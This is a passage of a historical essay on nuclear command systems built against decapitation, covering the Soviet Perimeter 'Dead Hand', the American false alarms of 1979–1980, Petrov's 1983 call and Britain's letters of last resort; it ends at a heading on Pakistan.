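The directive's plans for attacking the Soviet leadership conflicted with Carter's aim of keeping open the possibility of bargaining to end a war, because the attacks could kill the people he would need to bargain with. Jeremy Stone, who directed the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be left "to turn off the war" after the United States had destroyed the Soviet command centres. The option to withhold those attacks partly answers his objection. But military command was among the first targets, and Soviet leaders may have expected to be near it. They also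 could not know that a president would hold anything back.

The directive leaked within weeks. Edmund Muskie, the secretary of state, learned of it from the newspapers. His adviser on Soviet affairs, Marshall Shulman, warned that the reported emphasis on leadership targets could "only increase Soviet perceptions of vulnerability". The leaks did not include the section on launch on warning, which said that the United States would not rely on it but told planners to give the president that option. Two White House aides, William Odom and Jasper Welch, had objected that this was "operationally a very dangerous thing", but Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, insisted on keeping the option and prevailed.

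Ronald Reagan replaced the directive in October 1981 with one that Odom thought kept its general approach. Odom also thought that officials did little to carry out the change in doctrine. Soviet leaders had to judge the policy by the leaks and by the weapons the United States was building.

### The missiles that worried Moscow

In 1979 NATO decided to put 572 new missiles in Western Europe. They were 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, all for West Germany, and 464 slower cruise missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service (1983). Each carried one warhead. The 108 Pershings could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, which had more than a thousand missile silos, but they were about twice the number of weapons that Steinbruner thought would paralyse American command.

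Whether Pershing II could hit Moscow was disputed. The CIA's *Answer on Pershing II* (1982), a memorandum for the agency's acting director, gives the missile a nominal range of 1,800 kilometres, about 200 kilometres too short to reach Moscow from the bases in south-western Germany. But the manufacturer had originally claimed a potential range of 2,500 kilometres, which would have been enough, and the Soviet government knew about that claim. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* reported a warning that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, gave in West Germany in early 1983, which did not depend on Moscow being in range. He said only that the missile could reach "strategic targets deep in the Soviet Union in a few minutes".

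According to the CIA's memorandum, the Pershing II's range was only part of the problem for the Soviets. Their radars on the Polish border would first detect the missile about eight to ten minutes before impact, which the agency considered essentially useless as warning. The warhead could also steer during its descent, making it accurate enough to destroy buried command centres. The agency believed that Soviet officials complained publicly about range and flight time partly to hide their concern about this accuracy, which threatened to waste their long investment in bunkers.

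The official range was probably closer to the truth than the manufacturer's early claim. But planners in Moscow could hardly rely on a 200-kilometre margin in an American specification to protect the government, and some of the bunkers and communications sites farther west were within range anyway. The short flight time was an even greater problem for a state that depended on launching before it was hit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes the Soviet command system as based on launch on warning, and says that its Russian successor was set up to obtain permission within ten minutes. An attack arriving in eight to ten minutes would have used up nearly all of that time.

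Trident II, a submarine missile in Reagan's modernisation programme of October 1981, raised a similar fear for later years. It was expected to be accurate enough to threaten hardened targets from the sea, without bases in Germany. The missile was still in preliminary design when Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power* reviewed the programme, and it did not enter service until 1990.

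To get earlier warning of an attack, Soviet intelligence used a computer program from 1979 that estimated the risk of an American first strike from military, political and economic indicators. The program was called VRYAN, after the Russian words for a sudden nuclear missile attack. The Soviet Union also dug deeper bunkers and built Perimeter.

### Keeping someone alive to give the order

The Americans put most of their effort into keeping people alive and connected. Their best-known measure was the fleet of Boeing 747 command posts, then called the National Emergency Airborne Command Post. An attacker could not target the aircraft in flight, but Ashton Carter noted that a surprise attack from a submarine might destroy one on the ground, because the crew needed several minutes to board, start the engines and take off, and the missile might arrive in only ten.

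Starting in 1961, Strategic Air Command avoided that problem by always keeping at least one of its Looking Glass aircraft in the air with a general on board. The Navy's TACAMO ("take charge and move out") aircraft each trailed an antenna several miles long to pass orders to submarines. These aircraft would eventually need fuel and somewhere to land, and until then they might have to fly through radioactive dust.

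As a last resort, the United States could send the launch order by rocket. The Air Force fitted radio transmitters to a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri for its Emergency Rocket Communications System. Crews would record the order and fire a missile, which would broadcast it from high above the Earth to bombers, silos and submarines. The Soviet Perimeter system also used command rockets. The American rockets could replace a broken radio link, but someone with authority still had to give the order.

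Continuity-of-government planning was meant to keep such a person available. At President Carter's request, Brzezinski ordered unannounced evacuations of the White House, and Hays writes that these drills exposed serious weaknesses. Two further directives called for communications that could survive an attack and for better continuity of government, and Directive 59 required officials to carry them out alongside the new targeting policy. It also required at least two exercises a year involving the president and the secretary of defense, or their stand-ins. The journalist James Mann later reported that the Reagan administration secretly rehearsed sending three teams out of Washington, each with a cabinet member who was ready to become president.

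None of these measures guaranteed that a successor would reach a working aircraft in time, but they kept the decision with a person. The false alarms of the same years showed how useful that could be.

### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. The usual explanation, repeated in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports instead that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander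 later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact fault. His staff had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for one.

Ten fighters and the president's flying command post took off, though the president was not aboard. NORAD took about eight minutes to assess the warning. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that officers cancelled the alert because radars and satellites showed no sign of an attack. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. (A headline on the National Security Archive's website states that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "Attack Was Underway", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record.) Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

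A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of 1980. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and showed no missiles, so its officers could not see what they were sending out.

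On 28 May the error lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it. On 3 June, at about 2:26 in the morning, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then many more 18 seconds later. Within about two minutes bomber crews were going to start their engines. The numbers kept changing. The Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, records 2,020 land-based missiles on one screen and, later, 220 on another that had supposedly already landed. The Pacific commander's airborne command post took off. The alarm ended after about 33 minutes. On 6 June the false alert recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for 17 minutes.

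*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report on an investigation for the Senate, found that officers had three reasons to disbelieve their screens. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers on the screens followed no pattern an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The senators concluded that the United States had come nowhere near launching a nuclear war. They also recommended that the people who judge whether an attack is under way remain separate from the people who respond to it.

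*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from the declassified papers, gives a less reassuring account of the human response. On 3 June NORAD told Strategic Air Command early on that it saw no missiles, yet officers still called two conferences, the second of which led to the Pacific take-off. On 6 June crews started their engines again, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors. The article attributes this to checklists that had no instructions for when nobody trusted the machine. It adds that calling NORAD might not establish whether an attack was real if an AI system had produced the display and NORAD did not understand how.

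One of these alarms may have come within a minute of reaching the president. Robert Gates, who worked for Brzezinski, recalled that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began shortly before three in the morning and indicated 2,020 land-based and 200 submarine missiles, roughly the total Gates remembered.

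Soviet officers had much less evidence to check the alarm of 26 September 1983 against. Satellite data indicated that several Minuteman missiles had left their silos, but Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, correctly judged the report to be false (UPI, 2019). The usual explanation is that the satellites' sensors registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile exhaust. Soviet radars could not yet have detected missiles so far away, so Petrov had to decide before radar could confirm or rule out an attack. He later said that 23 minutes passed before he knew for certain that nothing had happened.

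Petrov apparently reasoned, partly, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. That makes sense for an attack on a whole arsenal, and missiles from American silos would have been a slow way to kill the Soviet leadership. But a decapitation strike might well begin with only a few missiles. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a single rocket carrying a Norwegian scientific experiment, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. The Federation of American Scientists suggests this may have been partly because the Russians feared that even one missile could disable their command with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger attack. They recognised their mistake after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before they would have had to decide whether to launch.

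## The Soviet Perimeter system, from the 1970s to today

Soviet leaders refused to give their generals standing permission to launch, but they still needed someone to order retaliation if an attack killed the leaders themselves. Perimeter, popularly called the Dead Hand, was part of their solution. Its command rockets, like those the Americans once kept in Missouri, broadcast a launch order to surviving missiles. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) applies the name more widely, to the whole procedure by which a backup command post could give the order once it had lost contact with the leaders. The paper describes Perimeter as only one of several channels that could transmit the order.

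Neither the Soviet nor the Russian government has published a full description of Perimeter. Much of what outsiders know comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces who helped build the system and started writing about it in 1993. The journalists David Hoffman and Nicholas Thompson both drew on him in 2009, and Podvig cites his book. Where these accounts agree, it may be only because they share a source.

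### How it works

In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). When the warning system raised an alarm and the General Staff (the central military headquarters) judged it valid, the duty officer set up a conference call over a secure network. The general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff probably all had to join. If they agreed, they sent the preliminary command from their "nuclear suitcases".

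The preliminary command launched nothing, so leaders could send it on fairly thin evidence. It also authorised at least one reserve command post to issue the launch order itself under certain conditions. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, sets out the sequence:

1. A high official switches the system on.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
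3. If they find one, the system checks whether any link to the General Staff's war room still works.
4. If every link is dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, and that person decides.

If a link still worked and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down. Its designers assumed that in that case somebody with proper authority was alive to give the order.

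Beudot's essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which draws heavily on Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), adds that the sensors also detected light and that three duty officers staffed a hardened spherical bunker. If they chose to launch, the command rockets would go up first and, during a flight of about half an hour, send the firing signal straight to the missiles in their silos, which would launch without any action by their crews. According to Beudot, the Soviet Union had 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles in 1985, with more than 6,400 warheads.

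Perimeter's designers required stronger evidence of an attack than the American order to the Atlantic commander, which apparently accepted silence as proof. Perimeter required both a loss of communications and signs of a nuclear explosion. A failed cable could not meet both conditions, nor could a reactor accident that left the telephones working.

It is less clear how much of an explosion was needed for a launch. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have chosen not to answer a single missile, or even a single detonation, because it could be an accident. A crew that had lost contact with Moscow would have had much less information to judge this.

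The procedure could also fail if a weapon that the radars missed killed all the leaders before they switched the system on. Podvig writes that they would normally send the preliminary command only after the warning system had detected a missile attack, so they had to be alive, in contact with one another and in agreement during the few minutes before the warheads landed. Leaders could avoid this problem by switching the system on early in a crisis, as Thompson's account allows, but it would then be active for much longer.

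Blair regarded the American arrangement as a version of Perimeter with "less technical gadgetry" and more people holding authority. But American commanders held their instructions for years at a time, while a Soviet bunker crew had no authority until the leadership sent the preliminary command.

### Development and the 1984 test

According to Beudot, Hoffman dates the start of Perimeter's development to 1974. That was years before Reagan's rhetoric, his missile-defence plan and the Pershing II missiles in West Germany, although Thompson explains the system largely by Soviet alarm at these. They may have made the project more urgent. Podvig traces the need for the system to the late 1960s, when a high-level commission recommended that the Soviet Union plan to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Such a plan requires a way to send orders after the warheads have landed.

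The project ran into difficulties, and Yarynich's superiors assigned him to perfect what West Hawaii Today (2012) calls a "troubled system, partially automatic". The most important known test took place on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart in what looked like a routine exercise. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructs the test from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and with American officials who confirmed key details.

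The General Staff first sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the missile unlock codes and enabled the station to operate on its own. The station then sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile, which launched from its silo toward a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

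This was good evidence that the radio relay worked, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the system, since Blair doesn't describe how the exercise simulated nuclear explosions, or whether it did. Any test short of a nuclear war would also have been weak evidence about the rest of the system.

Accounts differ on the type of command rocket. Blair identifies it as an SS-20, normally a medium-range missile. Military Review's *System "Perimeter"*, a less reliable source, names a purpose-built rocket, the 15A11. In both accounts, an SS-18 then flew to Kamchatka. *System "Perimeter"* also states that engineers finished work on the command rocket by March 1982 and that the system entered service in January 1985. Yarynich's accounts also give 1985 as the year it entered service.

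The bunker's location is a larger discrepancy. Beudot puts the crew under the Ural Mountains in 1985, but Blair placed the radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow, and in 1993 he described command posts in the Urals as still under construction. According to a chronology Podvig published in 2026, work on the best known of these, inside a mountain called Kosvinsky Kamen, began only in 1982. The first crews therefore probably sat near Moscow. In a later article, quoted in a comment under a post on Podvig's website, Blair wrote that the radio sites around Moscow had become vulnerable over 20 years and that Kosvinsky restored Russian confidence in retaliation.

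### Was a person always the last step?

Blair and Yarynich agreed that people had to switch the system on and that missile crews played no part in the final stage. They disagreed about what happened in the bunker between those two stages.

| Account | What people in the bunker do | Can the system launch without a human decision there? |
|---|---|---|
| Blair | A small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" | Nearly, because the rest is automatic |
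| Yarynich, in Thompson | The people on duty can launch, but don't have to | No |
| Hoffman, in Beudot | Three officers decide | No, but a well-drilled crew would probably launch |
| Podvig | Someone assesses the situation, with an unknown degree of freedom | Possible in principle, but the Soviet Union did not use it that way |
| Viktor Khalin, in Podvig | Depends on the mode | Yes, at the modernised command post |

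Some of the disagreement comes from loose wording. RAND, for instance, calls the Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from "national leadership". That description fits both a system in which three officers turn keys and one with nobody in the bunker. Blair's description is closer to Yarynich's than its tone suggests, since he also put a team in the bunker, but he did not suggest that the team might refuse to launch.

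Yarynich stressed that the crew could launch but did not have to. "I would like to underline can," he told Thompson. Hoffman quotes him describing the crew as a "last layer of sanity", since officers might see no point in retaliating once half the globe was in ruins. But when Thompson asked what he would do himself, alone in the bunker, Yarynich replied that he could not say.

A mistaken order offers some evidence of how Soviet officers behaved. Yarynich described in his book how the Rocket Forces' command centre once sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. Beudot, citing Hoffman, adds that in exercises many officers tried to call headquarters to confirm a launch order.

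This is encouraging about Soviet officers in general, but it doesn't apply well to Perimeter. Those officers were at their posts in peacetime with working telephones. The bunker crew would have authority only when there was nobody left to call, and the sensors would already have indicated a nuclear attack on their country. The command rockets would also bypass the divisions that caught the mistake.

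Podvig doubts that the final human step matters much if the rule is to launch once a set of conditions is met. He asks whether having an officer turn a key on seeing a red light is any different from sending the same signal straight to the key's circuit. He worries more about the earlier stages, where computers process warning data and people use the results to decide whether to send the preliminary command. An officer who follows a checklist without thinking adds little safety there either.

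His argument is strong if the crew does exactly what it was trained to do, but weaker if the crew might hesitate, notice that the sensor readings make no sense, or wait another hour for the radio to come back. Even a small chance of refusal is valuable because it could prevent a mistaken nuclear war, although it also makes retaliation less certain.

Khalin, a retired major general who took part in modernising the Kosvinsky command post after 2005, has written that it can now work "both in automated and in automatic mode". In Russian military usage, an automated system assists a human operator, while an automatic one works without one. Podvig comments that this capability also existed in the 1980s. This seems to conflict with his 2006 reply to a reader, which said that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. He may have been distinguishing the rockets from the command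 post, or he may have changed his mind.

The evidence most likely means that the Soviets kept a person in the bunker in practice, but that the equipment was so nearly automatic that removing that person would have been easy. It is unknown whether Russia has ever used the automatic mode that Khalin describes.

### The automatic version

Some Soviet officials did want a system that needed no crew. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party Central Committee's department for military industry, complained in an internal document that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. The top command would activate the system in a crisis. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), published on Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, notes that Belyakov added in parentheses that Moscow should notify the adversary. In Stanley Kubrick's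 1964 film, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but does not announce it in time to deter anyone, an error that Belyakov's notification would have avoided.

Yarynich told Thompson that before 1985 Soviet designers had produced several systems that could retaliate without human involvement, and that the high command rejected them all. Podvig likewise concludes from the documents that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the Soviet system never operated this way. Belyakov's complaint is good evidence that no such system was running when he wrote, but it does not show what happened in later years.

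Neither Yarynich nor Podvig quotes the high command's reasons. Fear of a mistake seems the most likely one, since Yarynich answered a question about malfunctions by saying that a person had to act at the end of the process. The designers of Soviet command and control also required an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. It is hard to see how anyone could have shown that a machine with no crew met that standard.

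An automatic system would also have been on for longer. If leaders normally send the preliminary command only during a half-hour alarm, switching the system on for a two-week crisis instead would keep it active 672 times as long, giving faults that much more time to occur. The sensors would be working through military movements, power cuts and perhaps conventional bombing. The system would have given leaders a way to retaliate even if an attack killed them before any alarm, and perhaps a more frightening deterrent.

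### Waiting out a doubtful warning

One claim about Perimeter is that it made nuclear war less likely by restraining Soviet leaders. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". A general who wanted to fire at once, before American missiles destroyed the Soviet ability to retaliate, would lose his best argument if retaliation was certain anyway. If radar showed an ambiguous signal, leaders could switch on Perimeter and wait, because nuclear explosions on Soviet soil are far easier to confirm than launches thousands of miles away.

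The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and simple arithmetic shows why. Let p be the chance that a warning is real, and let r again be the chance that the fallback retaliates once an attack has silenced the leaders. Assume that a real attack would silence them if they waited. Then

chance that waiting leaves a real attack unanswered = p(1 − r)

chance that launching at once starts a war by mistake = 1 − p.

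Take a leader who thinks the warning is as likely to be real as false, so p = 0.5. With no fallback, both chances are 0.5, and he will fire if he dreads an unanswered attack more than a mistaken war. With a fallback that works nine times out of ten, the chance of an unanswered attack falls to 0.05. He would now have to dread that outcome ten times as much before firing made sense to him. (The numbers are invented.)

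How much difference this made depends on what Soviet leaders would otherwise have done, and the sources disagree about that. Beudot and the Federation of American Scientists describe the Soviet Union as relying on launch on warning. Podvig argues that Soviet planners considered this and rejected it, because their radars would have detected an attack too late and they expected enough missiles to survive one. Under the procedure he describes, leaders waited for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before giving the launch order. They could wait because they did not need many weapons. One document suggests that the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive, and thought that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

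Podvig's version has better documentary support. If he is right, the Soviet Union already planned to wait before Perimeter was built, and the system made that plan more credible to the people who would have had to carry it out, at a time when the Pershing II was cutting their warning time to minutes. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was also preparing to launch while an attack was still under way, but this too depended on detecting the first explosions.

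Nobody has produced a case in which a Soviet or Russian leader held back because of Perimeter. The false alarm that Petrov dismissed in 1983 came before Perimeter entered service. Yeltsin waited in January 1995, when the system had existed for ten years, but no evidence connects his decision to it. The claim that Perimeter helped leaders hold back rests mainly on Yarynich, who was proud of what he had built, and Zheleznyakov.

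The argument also leaves out what happens when leaders switch the system on. This removes the physical block that prevents a launch in peacetime and gives a crew conditional authority just when sensors and radio links are under the most strain. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly grew in a crisis, which is when leaders would turn the system on. Perimeter probably lowered the danger of a hasty decision in Moscow and added a smaller danger of its own, but neither effect can be measured from the public record.

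### The secrecy objection

A fallback system cannot deter an adversary who doesn't know about it, and senior American officials seem not to have known about Perimeter. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson he had not known about it. When Thompson asked James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about a Soviet doomsday device, Woolsey said he hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that". The Soviet government had not even told its own chief arms negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky. The United States, by contrast, told the Soviet Union about its airborne command posts so that Soviet planners would know that destroying Washington might not prevent retaliation.

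Thompson gives two explanations for the silence. Soviet officers feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system if they knew about it. And if the system's purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders, only those leaders needed to know about it.

The second explanation answers the objection to the claim about restraint, but not to the claim about deterrence. American war plans at the time included attacks on the Soviet leadership, which some officials may have expected to weaken Soviet retaliation. Secrecy would have left any such belief intact, even though the system was ready to retaliate after such an attack.

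Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain even the basic principles of its command system to Washington, including its emphasis on waiting. He doubts that an explanation would have helped, since Americans had been very sceptical of the Soviet promise in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. Researchers who interviewed Soviet officials found that American analysts had also overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far the Soviet leadership was deterred, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

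A state can support a claim about its hardware more easily than a promise about its intentions. The Americans already had tracking data from the 1984 test, and the Soviet Union could have told them what the test was for. By 2009 Yarynich wanted Russia to publicise the system so that it could deter other states as well as restrain Russia's own leaders.

### Still on duty

Military Review writes that a modernised Perimeter took over in December 1990 and served until June 1995. These dates may well apply to only one set of command rockets, because Blair reported in 1993 that others were already on mobile SS-25 launchers. Russian officers have since described the system as active. In December 2011 General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty.

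On 31 July 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's former president and the deputy chairman of its Security Council, taunted Donald Trump with the system during an online quarrel. Trump had given Russia a deadline to end the war in Ukraine and told Medvedev to watch his words. Medvedev replied on Telegram that Trump should remember how dangerous the fabled Dead Hand could be. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. He did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered.

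By then, Perimeter was famous enough that its nickname alone could serve as a nuclear threat, and Trump responded with a military move that he made public. This public exchange differed from the quiet reassurance that Yarynich described. Medvedev had not announced any change in the system, and by the accounts above he could not have switched it on by himself. Trump was not threatening the kind of attack on Russia's leaders that would bring the system into use.

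Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (September 2026), based on an investigation with the *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, drew on more than two million Russian procurement documents. Between 2018 and 2024, the Russian military's orders for Object 1335, the command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, included enough steel for three Eiffel Towers, more than 600 kilometres of electric cable, ventilation systems designed for mines, and rock-drilling equipment.

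Russian state media responded to the findings in different ways. Yesina (2026) relayed them without dispute in *Russia Has Modernised the Perimeter Nuclear Retaliation System*, published in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. Two days later, Ikodinović (2026) dismissed them as untrue in *A Secret Bunker, the "Dead Hand" and a New Russian Nuclear Weapon*, published in the Serbian edition of Sputnik.

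Podvig agrees that Russia carried out a major upgrade but objects to the word "reactivated", because he says Russia never switched the system off. His main evidence is a poster, found by the Dossier Center, on the history of the military unit that runs the site. Its chronology convinces him that the command post had been operating for some time. The Dossier Center also quoted him in its own story, which he considers the best of the three. He sees no sign that the upgrade changed the post's purpose or reflects paranoia in the Kremlin, since any nuclear state needs a command system that can survive an attack.

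Some experts in Yesina's article saw more fear in it. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control specialist, thought Russia was worried about growing American capabilities. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at a Norwegian military academy, connected the work to American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. But the purchases that Danwatch documented came before June 2025, when the United States first dropped its heaviest bunker-busters there. The bombing may explain later work on the site, but not those purchases.

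Russia's declared policy has put more emphasis on responding quickly. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if Russia received reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that such statements may serve mainly to keep an attacker uncertain, since the conditions that led Soviet planners to prefer waiting still hold.

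## Which other states delegated, and which refused

If fear of decapitation leads states to delegate, it should do so most reliably in those with far fewer bunkers, airborne command posts and warheads than the superpowers. The record is mixed. Iraq and Britain both made arrangements in case their governments were killed. Pakistan probably loosens control early in a war, for reasons that only partly involve its leaders' safety. China feared for its leaders but apparently still refused to delegate.

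### Iraq's orders for an attack on Baghdad

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein believed the United States might use nuclear weapons against him. The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), a summary of talks by three scholars who studied records seized after the 2003 invasion, describes how Iraq rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but it had chemical and biological warheads. Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that commanders had advance authority to launch them if nuclear weapons hit Baghdad, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

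There is good evidence that Iraq got the weapons ready. Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programmes, told Saddam in January 1991 that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready for use. *Biological Warfare*, a chapter of the report by the American-led Iraq Survey Group, quotes Saddam as saying that month, "I need these germs to be fixed on the missiles". He wanted everyone ready from the 15th, the UN's deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait. In a transcript that Daily Alert quotes, he asked for the longest-lasting agents, "the many years kind". Iraq eventually admitted filling 25 missile warheads and 166 bombs with biological agents. The Iraq Survey Group also found that the missile command helped disperse the chemical and biological warheads before the war, so the missile commanders probably had the means to carry out such an order.

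The order itself is less certain. Iraqi officials described it in 1995, shortly after Iraq admitted to years of lying about its weapons, and they had a motive to make those weapons sound purely defensive. They also told the inspectors that the weapons were meant for use against a larger army. Some documents suggested that Iraq had deployed its chemical weapons for a surprise attack. The inspectors concluded that pre-delegation didn't rule out other uses, so it didn't prove that Iraq intended only to retaliate.

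The captured records offer some evidence that Saddam intended to use unconventional weapons only under certain conditions. In a conversation quoted in Trench Art's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*, he agreed to chemical warheads "only in case we are obliged and there is a great necessity". Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, argues that Saddam had planned to hit Israel with unconventional weapons in some circumstances, and held back because those circumstances never arose. But Saddam had told his staff not to write down anything about his secret weapons, and he later appointed a committee to erase the existing records. The Iraq Survey Group reports that when an American interviewer asked him in 2004 why he had not used the weapons in 1991, he replied, "Do you think we are mad?" He was speaking to his captors, and his answer is hard to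 reconcile with what he said in January 1991.

Some instruction of this kind probably existed. If it did, the war was a hard test of it. The coalition bombed Baghdad for weeks and disrupted communications, while Iraq fired 43 missiles at Israeli cities, all with conventional warheads. Nobody treated the bombing or the loss of communications as the trigger for using chemical or biological warheads, presumably in part because the reported condition, like Perimeter's, included a nuclear explosion. The US Department of Defense judged that problems with fuses and flight stability would have prevented an effective chemical or biological missile attack anyway.

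Saddam could delegate this authority even though he distrusted his officers, because permission to fire missiles at a foreign city after a nuclear attack on Baghdad would have been little use to anyone plotting a coup. Kevin Woods, one of the speakers at the Washington Institute, said that Saddam chose commanders of the Special Republican Guard, which protected him from coups, on the basis of nepotism, stupidity and cowardice. Informers watched every unit, and Saddam discouraged senior officers from talking to one another.

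### Britain's letters of last resort

British planners have also assumed that one heavy attack could destroy the government and its means of sending orders. John Gower, a retired rear admiral who commanded two submarines and later oversaw British policy on nuclear command, writes in *United Kingdom* (2019) that the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command could release nuclear weapons himself as a last resort. This lasted until submarines took over the strategic force in 1968. The submarines brought a different arrangement, which the government made public only in 2008.

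Soon after taking office, each British prime minister is briefed on the options and writes a letter to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines. Only the prime minister knows what is in the letters. Each submarine keeps its letter in a safe inside another safe, and officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, according to The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews*. In a crisis the prime minister can also name deputies to decide on a launch if the prime minister dies. The letters are a backup in case the deputies are dead too or cannot get an order to the submarine.

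Pollock, in *Instructions to a Trident Submarine Commander in Case of Nuclear Attack*, lists four instructions that a letter might contain:

1. Put yourself under American command, if the United States is still there.
2. Sail to Australia, if it is still there.
3. Attack Moscow.
4. Use your own judgement.

This list comes from a 2002 book review, not an official document. Tom Pashby's *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* reports that the Ministry of Defence, responding to a freedom of information request, said it held no record of the options. That is only weak evidence against the list because, according to Gower, the Cabinet Office gives the briefing.

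The submarine's commander opens the letter himself, but only after what Gower calls a "most complex and exhaustive process" that takes a considerable time. The best-known check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Arms Control Wonk (2007) describes one of the last tests as several days without the station's morning news programme, *Today*. Forces News mentions reports that submarines briefly went on nuclear alert in 2004 when a power cut silenced Radio 4 for 15 minutes. Even if they did, the crews were far from opening a letter, because 15 minutes is much shorter than the several days of silence that Arms Control Wonk describes.

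A submarine hidden in the Atlantic can wait before firing, but an American bomber commander in 1959 could not, because his aircraft might not have survived the next hour. British missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire and have no targets set.

Under this unusual division of the launch decision, the commander judges whether Britain has been destroyed, the prime minister has already decided how to respond, and the crew can carry out that decision because British submarines have no coded locks. Eisenhower's instructions permitted a commander to retaliate, while a British prime minister may use the letter to order retaliation, forbid it, or, under the fourth option, leave the whole decision to the commander. But the prime minister writes without knowing who will attack, why, or who will still be alive. The commander may know some of this by the time he opens the safe, but he can't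 ask the prime minister what to do. He and his crew could still refuse to follow the instructions, whatever they are.

Secrecy also lets a prime minister choose not to retaliate without weakening deterrence, since no enemy can count on that choice. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, said in a BBC documentary that he would have decided against retaliation if the decision had come to him, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Trident on the Radio* (2008).

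### Pakistan's short-range missiles

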